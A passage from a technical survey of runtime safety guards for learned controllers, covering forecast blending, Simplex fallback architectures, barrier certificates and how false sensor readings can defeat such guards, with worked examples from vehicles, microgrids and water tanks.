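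### Blending forecasts under constraints

*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems with limits on states and actions. It uses a weight λ to mix two forecasts of the system's unknown parameters, rather than two actions. One forecast comes from machine learning, and the other is a cautious nominal one, such as zero disturbance. The controller then plans from the mixed forecast using model predictive control.

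Averaging two permitted actions can give a forbidden one, as when one steers left of an obstacle and the other steers right. Planning from an averaged forecast avoids this, but only because Li assumes that any action that meets the limits for one possible value of the parameters meets them for all, so much of the safety guarantee depends on that assumption.

A forecast that covers the next k steps can only be scored k steps later. Delayed confidence learning therefore takes the weight from k steps ago and adjusts it in the direction that would have reduced the error of the forecast made then. Unlike in the 2022 version, the weight can rise again when forecasts improve.

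If e and n are the squared errors of the learned and nominal forecasts over the whole run, the main term in the bound on the competitive ratio depends on en/(e + n). This is zero when the learned forecast is perfect and never exceeds n, so the bound for a terrible forecast is little worse than if the forecast were ignored. Further terms account for the limited planning horizon and the time needed to learn the weight. For linear systems with quadratic costs, Li also proves a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to constant factors, under some conditions on the actuators and disturbances. Li states the lower bound for any controller, but the proof covers only controllers that blend with a weight. It therefore shows that a better choice of weight would not help much, but leaves open whether a different kind of controller could do better.

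In a simulated tracking task of 200 steps, an attacker corrupted the forecasts on two of every five steps during the middle third of the run. Ordinary model predictive control became unstable. Learning-Augmented Control cut its weight almost to zero and had the lowest total cost of the four controllers tested. However, the attack's timing favored Learning-Augmented Control, because the attack repeated every five steps, which was also the delay in the weight update. A weight learned from a corrupted forecast was therefore always used on another corrupted forecast, so an irregular attack would have been a harder test.

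### Staying within a set factor of the trusted controller

An operator may want a simpler guarantee, that the accumulated safety risk never exceeds, say, 1.2 times what the trusted controller would have incurred. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines this guarantee for pumps that fill a building's roof tank. The learned policy reduces costs and emissions by pumping when electricity is cheap and clean, while the trusted controller keeps the tank near its nominal level, since risk grows with the distance from that level.

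They prove that no fixed blend can meet this guarantee, for any factor, if the learned advice may be arbitrarily bad. With a weight of 1 per cent, advice to pump 2,000 cubic metres still adds 20 cubic metres to the mixture, a quarter of the capacity of the 80-cubic-metre tank in their case study. The problem remains with a real pump, which could not deliver 2,000 cubic metres, because if the trusted controller's own risk is close to zero, even a modest mistake exceeds any fixed multiple of it.

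Choosing the largest permissible weight each hour can also fail. Suppose the blended controller has used up its risk allowance and left the tank at 44 cubic metres, while the trusted controller would have left it at the nominal 40. In the next hour the trusted controller would add no risk from the water level, but the real tank is already 4 cubic metres above nominal, and no action can correct that in time to avoid exceeding the allowance.

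Yang and colleagues solve this by holding part of the allowance in reserve. The guard simulates the tank as it would be under the trusted controller and accepts an action only if

risk so far + q(x′ − x′_T)² ≤ (1 + s) × the trusted controller's risk so far,

where x′ and x′_T are the next levels in the real and simulated tanks, s is the permitted excess (0.2 in the example above), and q is large enough to cover the worst future consequences of the gap. They prove that the trusted controller's action then always remains available, so the promise holds every hour. A smaller s makes q larger and leaves the learned policy less freedom.

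### When the state reading is false

All four papers assume accurate measurements. In the 2021 model, the controller observes the state and the latest disturbance exactly. The 2022 algorithm uses the exact state for the learned policy, the fallback and the weight update. Li acknowledges that his analysis assumes perfect observation once the delay has passed, and Yang and colleagues give the guard the true water level.

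If an attacker can reach only the learned policy's input, the 2022 method offers some protection. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it requires the policy's error to vanish as the state approaches zero, and shifting the reading by a fixed amount causes an error even there. But the weight still falls on schedule, and the fallback then brings the state back using accurate readings.

A false reading that reaches every component also distorts the evidence for the weight. A controller usually works out the disturbance by comparing the new state with the one its model predicted from the old state. If the reading error is v before the step and v′ after it, the apparent disturbance is

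w + v′ − Av.

In the one-dimensional system, where A is 1.2, reading errors of at most 0.05 can create an apparent disturbance of up to 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. An attacker can use this to make wrong forecasts look right. Suppose there is no real disturbance, but the forecasts predict pushes of +0.11 and −0.11 in turn. If the attacker alternates the reading error between −0.05 and +0.05, every forecast appears correct, and the self-tuning rule sets the weight to 1. The controller then counters pushes that don't exist, and the true state swings between −0.05 and 0.05 while every reading shows zero. With the fallback alone, the same reading errors would cause swings of only about 0.023. The extra harm is small in this example, but the rule has given the maximum weight to forecasts that were wrong every time. The attacker can also make accurate forecasts look wrong, which worsens performance.

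The 2022 rule is harder to exploit in this way because its weight can only fall. False readings can delay the handover to the fallback but not prevent it, except for a reading of exactly zero, which stops the weight from falling. An attacker can produce that reading only while the true state is within ε of zero.

After the handover, the fallback still acts on false readings. As with the distance rule, these can hold the state away from zero indefinitely, so the theorem's guarantee that the state shrinks to zero no longer holds. The competitive ratio in the 2022 theorem compares total costs over an unlimited time. The best possible controller brings the state to zero at a finite total cost, whereas the attacked system incurs a small cost at every step forever. Its competitive ratio is therefore infinite, however small the reading error.

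The water tank's guard fails differently if the sensor reports 40 cubic metres, the same level as in the simulated tank, when the real tank holds 30. The guard records no risk from the level, holds nothing in reserve and may let the learned policy delay pumping until electricity is cheaper. Switching to the trusted controller's action wouldn't help, because the guard calculates that action for the simulated tank. The action would replace the water people use but leave the real tank 10 cubic metres short.

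## Switching when the fallback could no longer recover

A learned action that differs greatly from the fallback's may still be harmless, as long as the fallback could take over afterwards and keep the system safe. The Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, relies on this. The learned policy corresponds to its high-performance controller, the fallback to its baseline controller, and the guard to its decision module. The guard checks whether the learned action could take the system out of the recoverable region within one step, rather than comparing the two actions.

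### The rule and its proof

Let R be the recoverable region, β(x) the fallback's action in state x, and f(x, u) the next state after action u. The fallback keeps the system in R, so f(x, β(x)) is in R for every x in R. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls the condition for handing control to the fallback the forward switching condition. It must hold whenever the learned action u_L would take the system to a state f(x, u_L) outside R. It may also hold in other cases, which reduces performance but not safety.

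The proof of safety is a short induction. Suppose the current state is in R. If the guard accepts u_L, the next state is in R, because otherwise the guard would have switched to the fallback. If the guard refuses u_L, the next state is f(x, β(x)), which is in R by the definition of R. The same argument applies at every later step. Since R contains no unsafe states, a system that starts in R stays safe forever. A physical system moves between steps, so the guard must also refuse an action that could take it through an unsafe state before the next check.

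Suppose the state of the earlier one-dimensional system, x′ = 1.2x + u, must stay within 4 of zero, with actions limited to a magnitude of 1. The fallback, −0.7x cut off at the limit, keeps any state in this range from leaving it, so the whole range is recoverable. At a state of 0, the guard accepts every possible action, because none can move the state more than 1 from zero. At a state of 4, the fallback applies −1 and the guard accepts only actions between −1 and −0.8. The set of accepted actions therefore shrinks towards the edge without an engineer having to tune a threshold.

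The induction uses the true state in the guard's prediction and the fallback's action, but it holds however the network chose u_L. The guarantee therefore holds for perturbations of any size if an attacker can alter only the network's input. It can fail if the guard receives the wrong state. For example, if the true state is 4 but the guard receives 3.9, it would accept an action of −0.68, and the next state would be 4.12. Phan and colleagues assume that the network and the fallback both have the full state, and they warn that reconstructing it from incomplete measurements is error-prone.

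### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues add a reverse switching condition, which returns control to the learned policy. This condition has to be stricter than the absence of danger, or the two controllers might alternate rapidly. One version simulates the learned policy for the next few steps and returns control if none of them would trigger a switch to the fallback. Another waits until the state is far enough from the point where the guard would switch to the fallback again. When their simulated rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback takes over if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 metres away. The guard returns control only when the distance is at least 0.81 metres.

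Rapidly alternating between two controllers can destabilise a system that either would stabilise alone. In the earlier example with two numbers, p and q, suppose the controllers take turns from p = q = 1, starting with the fallback. Then q is 5.25 after two steps and about 23.6 after four, and it keeps growing about 4.5-fold every two steps. Both numbers shrink in the long run if the fallback takes six steps before each step of the learned policy, but not if it takes five.

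Control engineers call such a minimum stay the dwell time. If R is invariant, safety doesn't depend on the dwell time, because the induction covers every switching pattern. The guard would stop the growth at the edge of R, although the system might keep oscillating inside it.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a dwell time for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The fallback steers towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second. They estimated its recoverable region by simulating 11,907 starting conditions on 100 random paths each. From the states they accepted, the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from the path and took up to 12.45 seconds to settle, so they set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds. Their guard shrinks the region by 0.05 metres to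 allow for the distance the robot can cover in one step, instead of predicting the effect of each action.

The table shows the results on a square track with sharp corners. Jäger and colleagues stopped one policy's training early to make it unsafe.

| Controller | Largest distance from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
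| Fully trained policy with guard | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Undertrained policy alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained policy with guard | 0.936 | 0.500 |

The guard kept both policies within the required 1 metre, but under both the robot strayed further than the 0.681 metres predicted in simulation. Jäger and colleagues explain that the track's sharp turns created situations the simulations hadn't covered. The region is therefore an estimate and not a certificate, and the robot met the requirement only because the 1-metre limit left a margin above the predicted distance.

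On this track, the fully trained policy with the guard was no faster than the fallback alone and strayed further from the path. Jäger and colleagues partly blame the long dwell time, which keeps the robot on the slow fallback for at least 12 seconds after every switch. On a gently curving track, the guarded policy was about 9 per cent faster than the fallback and slightly more accurate.

### A switching condition from a barrier certificate

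A microgrid is a local network of power sources and consumers that can run with or without the main grid. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the output voltage of a microgrid's solar panels. This voltage must stay within 3 per cent of 0.48 kilovolts. Their fallback is a droop controller, a standard design that adjusts voltage in proportion to deviations in power. In an industrial power-system simulator, the neural network brought the voltage close to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, depending on the configuration, while the fallback took 102 to 116 milliseconds.

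Their barrier certificate is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state. Under the fallback it satisfies

ḣ + σ(h) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. At h = 0 this is the edge condition that Wang, Cohen and colleagues describe: h can't fall. All states with h above zero are therefore recoverable.

Before accepting an action, the guard has to know whether h will still be positive after one control period η, which is 3.2 milliseconds here. An earlier Simplex design computed every state that the system could reach in that time, which takes a lot of computation. Damare and colleagues use a Taylor expansion instead, which estimates the future value of h from its present value and its rates of change:

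ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + h⁽¹⁾η + h⁽²⁾η²/2! + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

Here h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th time derivative of h in state x under action u, which follows from the system's equations. The estimate leaves out the higher terms, and the resulting error is at most

λ(u) = max |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!,

where the maximum covers all states within the equipment's operating limits. The guard switches to the fallback if ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0. It also switches if the state could cross an operating limit within one period, because the error bound doesn't apply beyond those limits.

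For example, suppose that h = 1 − x², the state moves at speed u and a period lasts 0.1. At x = 0.9 with u = 1, h is 0.19 and falls at a rate of 1.8, so the estimate with n = 1 is 0.19 − 0.18 = 0.01. This is positive, but subtracting λ, which is also 0.01, leaves zero, so the guard switches. The switch is justified because the action would take x to exactly 1, where h is zero.

The calculation takes little compute because h is a polynomial, with between 41 and 92 terms in the three configurations that Damare and colleagues tested. However, their proof treats ĥ − λ as a lower bound on h throughout the period, when it is a bound only at the end, so h could in principle dip below zero in between and recover. Checking the lowest value of the estimate over the whole period would fix the proof, and with such short periods the difference is probably tiny.

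The reverse condition, which returns control to the network, also has a gap. It requires the state to be far enough from the operating limits and h ≥ mη|ḣ|, so that h would stay positive for about m more periods at its present rate of change. Damare and colleagues call this condition a heuristic that doesn't affect safety, but their published decision rule doesn't apply the forward condition in the step when control returns, so the network could take one unrecoverable action. Phan and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the reverse condition never hold when the forward condition does.

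To see whether the guard switched too early, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the guard switched at an average of 0.4921 kilovolts, which was 0.46 per cent below the limit and about three periods before a violation. The guard therefore sacrifices little performance, but a voltage reading only half a per cent too low could eliminate this margin.

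The certificate applies to a mathematical model of the microgrid, and the model's voltages differed from the simulator's by up to 0.21 per cent. The switching condition does not account for this difference, and Damare and colleagues leave noise and uncertainty to future work.

### What the microgrid attack tested

For the attack test, Damare and colleagues started from 100,000 initial states and searched nearby for states in which the network would propose an unrecoverable action. They found 8 adversarial states with only the solar panels connected, 6 after adding a diesel generator and 5 after adding a battery as well. All of these states led to a safety violation when the network ran alone, but none did with the guard.

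The adversarial states in the test by Damare and colleagues were the true starting states of the runs, although their remark that a real attacker might be able to modify only some of the state variables makes the test sound like an attack on the sensors. The guard received the current state, the network and the fallback took the same measurements as input, and they describe no run in which a reading was wrong. The test therefore shows that the guard can prevent harm from rare mistakes by the network when all readings are correct, but it provides no evidence about false observations.

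It is also a weak test of the switching condition, because the search looked specifically for states where the network's action would trigger it. The runs do confirm that these actions were dangerous and that the fallback could recover from them. Depending on m, the network was back in control after an average of 7 to 19 periods (at most about 0.06 seconds).

### Retraining the network after a switch

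Neural Simplex uses each refused action to train the network further. The system never carries out the action, but stores it as a training example with a large penalty. While the fallback is in control, the network runs in shadow mode, where it still proposes an action at every step but has no influence on the system. A separate module simulates one step of each proposed action and assigns the penalty if the action was unrecoverable, or the ordinary performance reward if it wasn't. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the network so that it is less likely to propose unrecoverable actions once it regains control.

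If the fallback's action replaces each unrecoverable action during training and the network learns only from the replacement, the network never learns what was wrong with its own action and keeps proposing others like it. Phan and colleagues trained networks this way to balance a pendulum, and all 1,000 test runs ended in an unrecoverable action. When they penalised the unrecoverable actions instead, none of the test runs ended in one. Both results held for two different learning algorithms.

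In 10,000 simulated runs of the rover, the guard switched to the fallback in 456, which led to about 71,000 updates of the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a fallback from 1,000 starting positions. The number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Extending the ordinary training by 3 million updates only changed these figures to 78 and 879. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to the retraining's focus on states near the switching boundary.

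They also tested the guard on an artificial pancreas, which supplies insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. It can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the fallback's safest action is to turn off the pump, and blood glucose may keep falling for some time afterwards. Even if glucose is safe now, it may therefore be too late for the fallback to keep it safe. To check, the guard simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose starts to rise again. With a deliberately undertrained network, the guard switched in 250 of the first 400 runs. The network was then retrained, and the guard didn't switch in any of the remaining 9,600.

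Damare and colleagues adopted the same approach for the microgrid. When they set m to 3 or 4, which kept the fallback in control for longer, the retrained networks no longer caused violations from any known adversarial state. With m = 2, some states still caused violations. They don't report searching for new adversarial states, so the retrained networks may simply have different weaknesses. They also found that training on the fallback's actions worked about as well as shadow mode. This doesn't necessarily contradict the pendulum result, because their training data also included the refused actions and the penalties for them.

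None of the Neural Simplex experiments used false observations. In a real attack, false observations could also corrupt the retraining, because the module would simulate each proposed action from the wrong state. It might then penalise safe actions and reward dangerous ones.

### Isolating the guard and the fallback

The induction also assumes that nobody has tampered with the guard or the fallback. This is hard to ensure if they share an operating system with the network, which usually depends on large software libraries from outside suppliers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) separates them from the network with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs the network on ordinary Linux. The other runs the guard and the fallback, reads the sensors they need and controls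 the motors, so the network can only propose actions. The guard can also switch to the fallback if the network responds too late.

Nesti and colleagues built two physical systems this way. The first balances a pendulum on the end of a motorised arm. Its guard calculates xᵀPx, which is zero when the pendulum is balanced and below 1 throughout the estimated recoverable region. The fallback takes over when this value reaches 1 and keeps control until the value drops below 0.1. In one test, a strong push led the network to drive the pendulum towards instability, and the fallback recovered it.

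This guard tests only the current state, not the one the learned action would lead to, because the 4-millisecond control cycle left little time for prediction. A single bad action could therefore take the pendulum beyond recovery before the guard reacts, so the proof by induction doesn't apply. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that it never happened in their experiments and that the estimated region is much smaller than the true one.

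The second system is a wheeled rover that drives through a corridor. Its guard uses a laser distance sensor to limit the rover's speed in two zones near obstacles and stop it in a third. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated cyber-attack, an outside user doubled the network's output, raising the maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The guard reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover completed the course without an emergency stop.

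That attack altered the network's output, not the sensor readings. Isolation is effective here because the guard checks the network's proposed actions against its own readings, even if an intruder in the network's virtual machine has corrupted the network, its copy of the readings or those actions. Misleading camera images can't affect the rover's guard or fallback, since both use only the laser sensor. Isolation could also help against attacks like the one by Fan and colleagues, who altered a robot's camera images in software, provided the guard's virtual machine received the images first.

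Isolation can't correct a reading that is already false when it arrives. In the rover, the guard's virtual machine reduces the laser data to three distances, uses them for the guard and the fallback, and also sends them to the network. If an attacker deceives the laser sensor, all three components receive false distances even though the software is working as intended. The hypervisor prevents later tampering with the readings, but it has no separate measurement of the corridor to check them against. To withstand such an attack, the guard or the fallback needs something the attacker can't falsify, such as a second sensor or a sequence of commands stored before the attack.

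## A braking vehicle with a false distance reading

A false reading can defeat the Simplex guard even if the fallback itself needs no readings. A vehicle approaching an obstacle shows how.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 48 metres away. Its fallback is to brake as hard as it can, which is also the example of a simple fallback that Phan and colleagues use. A vehicle with speed v and maximum deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. This vehicle can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres. The guard makes a decision every half second, and the learned policy now proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared.

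### A sound fallback called too late

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, worked out when a robot may safely accelerate. The distance to the obstacle must exceed

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where A is the acceleration and ε, in this formula only, is the longest time until the next decision. The first term is the stopping distance at the present speed. The second covers the distance travelled before the next decision and the extra braking distance for the speed gained. Using a theorem prover, they showed that a robot that brakes whenever this condition fails never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof is an induction in which the distance to the obstacle always stays above v²/(2b).

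If the vehicle in the example accelerated, it would cover 10.25 metres in the next half second and reach 21 metres per second. Stopping from that speed would take another 44.1 metres, for a total of 54.35 metres. With a correct reading of 48 metres, the guard blocks the acceleration, and the vehicle brakes and stops 8 metres before the obstacle.

Suppose an attacker adds 8 metres to the reading. The guard receives 56 metres, which is more than the 54.35 it requires, and accepts the acceleration. Half a second later the obstacle is 37.75 metres away and the vehicle needs 44.1 metres to stop. If the attack continues, the reading is 45.75 metres, so the guard refuses further acceleration and calls the fallback. The vehicle brakes fully but still hits the obstacle at about 8 metres per second.

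The fallback worked correctly. Full braking doesn't depend on the distance reading, so the attacker couldn't alter it. It would have prevented the collision if the guard had called it at the first decision. The false reading affected only the guard's decision whether to call the fallback. That decision needs its own proof, based on the readings the guard will actually receive.

Much smaller errors can also make the guard accept an unsafe action. If the obstacle is 54 metres away, adding 0.4 metres to the reading is enough. Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, analysed a vehicle with the same kind of rule and concluded that the rule leaves no room for sensing errors. A false speed can have the same effect as a false distance. If the guard correctly reads 48 metres but receives a speed of 18 instead of 20 metres per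 second, it calculates that accelerating requires only 45.35 metres and accepts that action.

### A margin for the reading error

If the distance reading is never wrong by more than 8 metres, the guard can subtract 8 metres from it before applying the rule. It then accepts the acceleration only if the reading exceeds 62.35 metres. The true distance then exceeds 54.35 metres, so the induction by Mitsch and colleagues still works. If the guard rejects the acceleration, the vehicle brakes, which is safe whatever the reading.

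The table compares the two guards at 20 metres per second, with the policy proposing to accelerate.

| True distance (m) | Reading (m) | Guard without margin | Guard with 8-metre margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | Brakes, stops in time | Brakes, stops in time |
| 48 | 56 | Accelerates, collides | Brakes, stops in time |
| 56 | 56 | Accelerates safely | Brakes unnecessarily |
| 48 | 63 | Accelerates, collides | Accelerates, collides |

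The third row shows that the guard can block a safe action. At a true distance of 56 metres, accelerating would leave 1.65 metres to spare, but the guard blocks it because the same reading could come from a true distance of 48 metres. An attacker can make this worse by lowering the readings. If every reading is 8 metres too short, the guard blocks acceleration at any true distance up to 70.35 metres.

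In the last row, the 15-metre error exceeds the margin. The harm depends on how far the error exceeds the assumed limit. If the excess is at most 1 metre, the vehicle is never more than 1 metre short of the distance it needs to stop, so it hits the obstacle at no more than about 3.2 metres per second. The shortfall doesn't build up over successive decisions, because the guard checks each acceleration separately and braking doesn't increase the shortfall. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar result for a more general type of guard, which keeps the system inside the original safe set when errors are small and inside an enlarged set when they are larger. Limiting the overshoot in this way is useful if the vehicle has to stop before a painted line, but much less useful if it has to stop before a wall.

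If engineers estimate the largest error from data, the margin holds only with some probability. If each reading independently had a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the margin, the chance of at least one reading doing so in a minute would be about 70 per cent. The probability also falls when several quantities must stay within their limits at once. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate that if 13 independent estimates each have a 95 per cent chance of being within their limits, the chance that all of them are is only 51 per cent. These probabilities need not hold under attack, because an attacker can choose errors that don't follow the same statistics.

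The extra distance that allows for error in the speed reading has to grow with speed. If the reading is 2 metres per second too low, the guard needs an extra 9.8 metres at 20 metres per second, but only 5.8 metres at 10. Xiang and colleagues therefore add 2 metres per second to the measured speed before applying the rule. With a suitably cautious starting distance, their vehicle always stays more than 2 metres from the obstacle when the sensors are accurate. If an attacker changes the speed reading by up to 1 metre per second, the vehicle still stays at least half a metre away.

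The margin for distance remains sufficient during braking because full braking ignores the readings. A fallback that relied on the readings would respond to further errors, so its true path could drift from the predicted one. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) allow for this drift by surrounding the predicted path with an envelope that contains the true path and requiring the whole envelope to be safe. They prove that there is then always an action within the actuators' limits that keeps the true state safe. The proof assumes a known limit on the measurement noise at all times and a model of the system with no outside disturbances.

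### When no action is safe in every possible state

A reading of 56 metres with an error of up to 8 metres could come from any true distance between 48 and 64 metres. Braking is safe at all of them, which is why the margin works. No margin can help if the possible states require different actions:

If two states can produce the same observation, and no single action is safe in both, no guard that uses only that observation can guarantee safety.

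The guard and its fallback receive the same observation in both states, so they carry out the same action in both. Every action is unsafe in at least one of the two states, and the system may be in that state. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities of an unsafe action in each state still add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least a half.

Suppose the vehicle is still travelling at 20 metres per second but the obstacle is only 30 metres away. Even with full braking, it would hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second. The obstacle blocks the middle of the road and one side, so the vehicle could steer past on the other side, but the camera image is the same whether the obstacle is on the left or the right. With a correct observation, a fallback that steers could recover from either state, but with this image no fallback can be sure of recovering, because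 it cannot tell which side is open.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), an early proposal for a guard that accounts for errors in its readings, avoids this case by assuming that every measurement uniquely determines the state.

Wan and colleagues prove a related limit for observations that differ only slightly. Take an action that is safe in state x but unsafe in state x′. Let 1 − β be the probability that the guard permits it in x, and let α be the largest acceptable probability that the guard permits any unsafe action in x′. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of observations. It is 0 if the observations have the same distribution and 1 if they always reveal which state is the true one. Then

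α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The guard permits the action in x′ with probability at most α. Its decision depends only on the observations, so it permits the action in x with probability at most α + δ. Hence 1 − β ≤ α + δ. If α is 0.01 and δ is 0.2, the guard permits the action in at most 21 per cent of the cases in which it is safe.

This also shows that the margin's restriction on acceleration in the braking example is unavoidable. An attacker can make a true distance of 48 metres look exactly like one of 56, so δ is 0. A guard that never permits acceleration at a true 48 metres must therefore always refuse it at a true 56 metres too. Wan and colleagues trace the basic idea to earlier research, including Lin and Wonham's 1988 work on supervisory control, which showed that a controller can't meet its specification if situations it can't tell apart require conflicting decisions.

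### Ways out

One way to make the guard less conservative is to reduce the possible error in the distance reading. If the reading could be wrong by at most 1 metre, the guard would accept the acceleration at a reading of 55.35 metres, so it would no longer refuse it when the distance is correctly read as 56 metres. Better sensors can reduce the error. Intrusion detection can too, since Xiang and colleagues note that an attacker may have to keep the change small to remain unnoticed. The guard stays just as safe as long as the assumed limit on the error is correct.

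Another approach is to act cautiously earlier, while one action is still safe in every possible state. The vehicle in the left-or-right example could have braked safely until it came too close to the obstacle to stop. If it can reliably detect obstacles from 50 metres away, it can travel at up to 20 metres per second, because it covers at most 10 metres before the next decision and needs 40 to brake. It can then stop without determining which side the obstacle is on. With a detection range of 25 metres, its speed limit would be about 13.5 metres per second.

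*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses this kind of rule, requiring that the longest stopping distance not exceed the range at which the system is guaranteed to detect an obstacle, because an undetected obstacle could be just beyond that range. Sensor processing time reduces the usable distance. A robot controller in *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022) may steer and accelerate only if it can stop before leaving the area that was visible when it made the decision. Both rules rely on the sensors to detect obstacles within range, so they don't protect against an attacker who can hide an obstacle completely.

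Another sensor can help if it distinguishes between states that require different actions and the attacker can't also falsify its readings. In the left-or-right example, even a sensor that only detects whether something is on the left would be enough.

A guard can also use past actions and observations to rule out some states. The guard in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tracks every state the system could be in and permits an action only if the system could still meet its goal safely from every state that might follow. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) likewise bases the permitted actions on the whole history of actions and observations.

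Suppose the vehicle has been travelling at a steady 20 metres per second and its distance reading half a second ago was 74 metres. With an error of at most 8 metres, the obstacle was then at least 66 metres away and must now be at least 56 metres away. The guard can therefore accept the acceleration at a reading of 56 metres, which it would have refused without memory. But if the true distance is now 48 metres and the attacker adds 8 metres to every reading, the earlier reading is 66 metres and the present one is 56. Both readings give the same minimum distance of 48 metres now, so the earlier one doesn't help and the guard has to brake.

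Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested a guard against this kind of consistent deception in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. Their attacker can falsify a limited number of sensors by any amount. In a simulation, a vehicle had eight sensors, two for each of its two position coordinates and two velocities, and the attacker controlled three of them. The false readings described a vehicle moving in a physically plausible way from a different starting point. Three quantities had conflicting readings, which would allow eight combinations, but recent measurements ruled out four because changes in position have to match the velocity. The guard couldn't tell which of the remaining four was true, so it chose actions that met the safety condition for all of them, and the vehicle stayed inside its permitted area. The guard's guarantee holds only as long as such an action exists.

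## Checking the action against every state the observation allows

To choose an action that suits every possible state, a guard must first calculate which states are possible. This is easy with a distance sensor, because an error of up to 8 metres means a range of 8 metres on either side of the reading. With a camera, a neural network estimates position from the image, and the same small change to every pixel may shift that estimate slightly or a lot, depending on the image. GUARDIAN, the guard by Rober and colleagues, calculates a new range for every image and tests the proposed action against the worst state in that range.

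### From a perturbed image to a range of states

Neural network verification calculates limits that a network's output cannot exceed for any input in a given range. Testing many perturbed images can't establish such limits, because the worst image may be untested.

Each unit in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose a network has one input y and two such units, max(0, y + 1) and max(0, y), and outputs the first minus the second. When y is between 0.4 and 0.6, the first unit is between 1.4 and 1.6 and the second is between 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the second range from the first gives an output between 0.8 and 1.2, although the true output is always 1. The computed range is too wide because the subtraction ignores that both units rise together.

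CROWN, the verification method that Rober and colleagues use, avoids much of this loss by expressing the limits as straight-line functions of the input. In the example, (y + 1) − y gives exactly 1. If a unit's weighted sum can be either positive or negative, its output bends at zero, so CROWN encloses the output between two straight lines. This can make the final range too wide but never too narrow.

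In GUARDIAN, the attack changes each pixel of the true image by at most ε. Verifying the network over every image within ε of the received one gives a range that contains the estimate the network would have produced without the attack. That estimate may be wrong by up to e, so the guard widens the range by e at both ends. The resulting range S contains the true state.

### Scoring a state by its worst future

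The guard then needs a score for each state in S. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates one by treating safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system safe and the disturbance tries to push it out. Let c(x) be the present safety margin, which for the aircraft could be 10 metres minus its distance from the centreline. The value function V(x), the smallest margin the system will meet from x onwards, satisfies

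V(x) = min{ c(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The calculation starts with V = c and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. Suppose the one-dimensional system x′ = 1.2x + u, with actions between −1 and 1, must stay within 6 of zero. At a state of 5.5, the present margin is 0.5. But even if the controller takes the best action, −1, at every step, the state moves to 5.6, 5.72, 5.86 and then 6.04, so V(5.5) is negative after four rounds. V ends up non-negative only for states within 5 of zero, which form the recoverable region.

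Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) point out in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the standard calculation of this score lets the controller choose each action with knowledge of the true state, which it may not know when observations are false. They avoid the problem by analysing a fixed controller before deployment, so that the estimation error becomes another disturbance. Rober and colleagues object that this requires a model of the whole control loop, which is hard to obtain for complicated systems. GUARDIAN keeps the standard V and adds an assumption to its proof to make up for the missing knowledge.

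### The rule and its proof

The score of an action u is its worst outcome over all states in S and all allowed disturbances:

Φ(S, u) = min_{s in S, d} V(f(s, u, d)).

The guard carries out the proposed action u if Φ(S, u) ≥ 0. Otherwise it carries out u*, the action with the highest Φ. This fallback action is chosen using the range of states allowed by the same perturbed image the estimator receives, not by a separate controller with its own sensors.

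In the earlier one-dimensional example, the limit was 4, the true state was 4 and the reading was 3.9. An ordinary Simplex guard accepted an action of −0.68, which took the state to 4.12. If the reading error is at most 0.1, GUARDIAN checks the action against every state from 3.8 to 4.0. From 4.0, only actions of −0.8 or lower keep the state within the limit, so GUARDIAN rejects −0.68 and applies −1.

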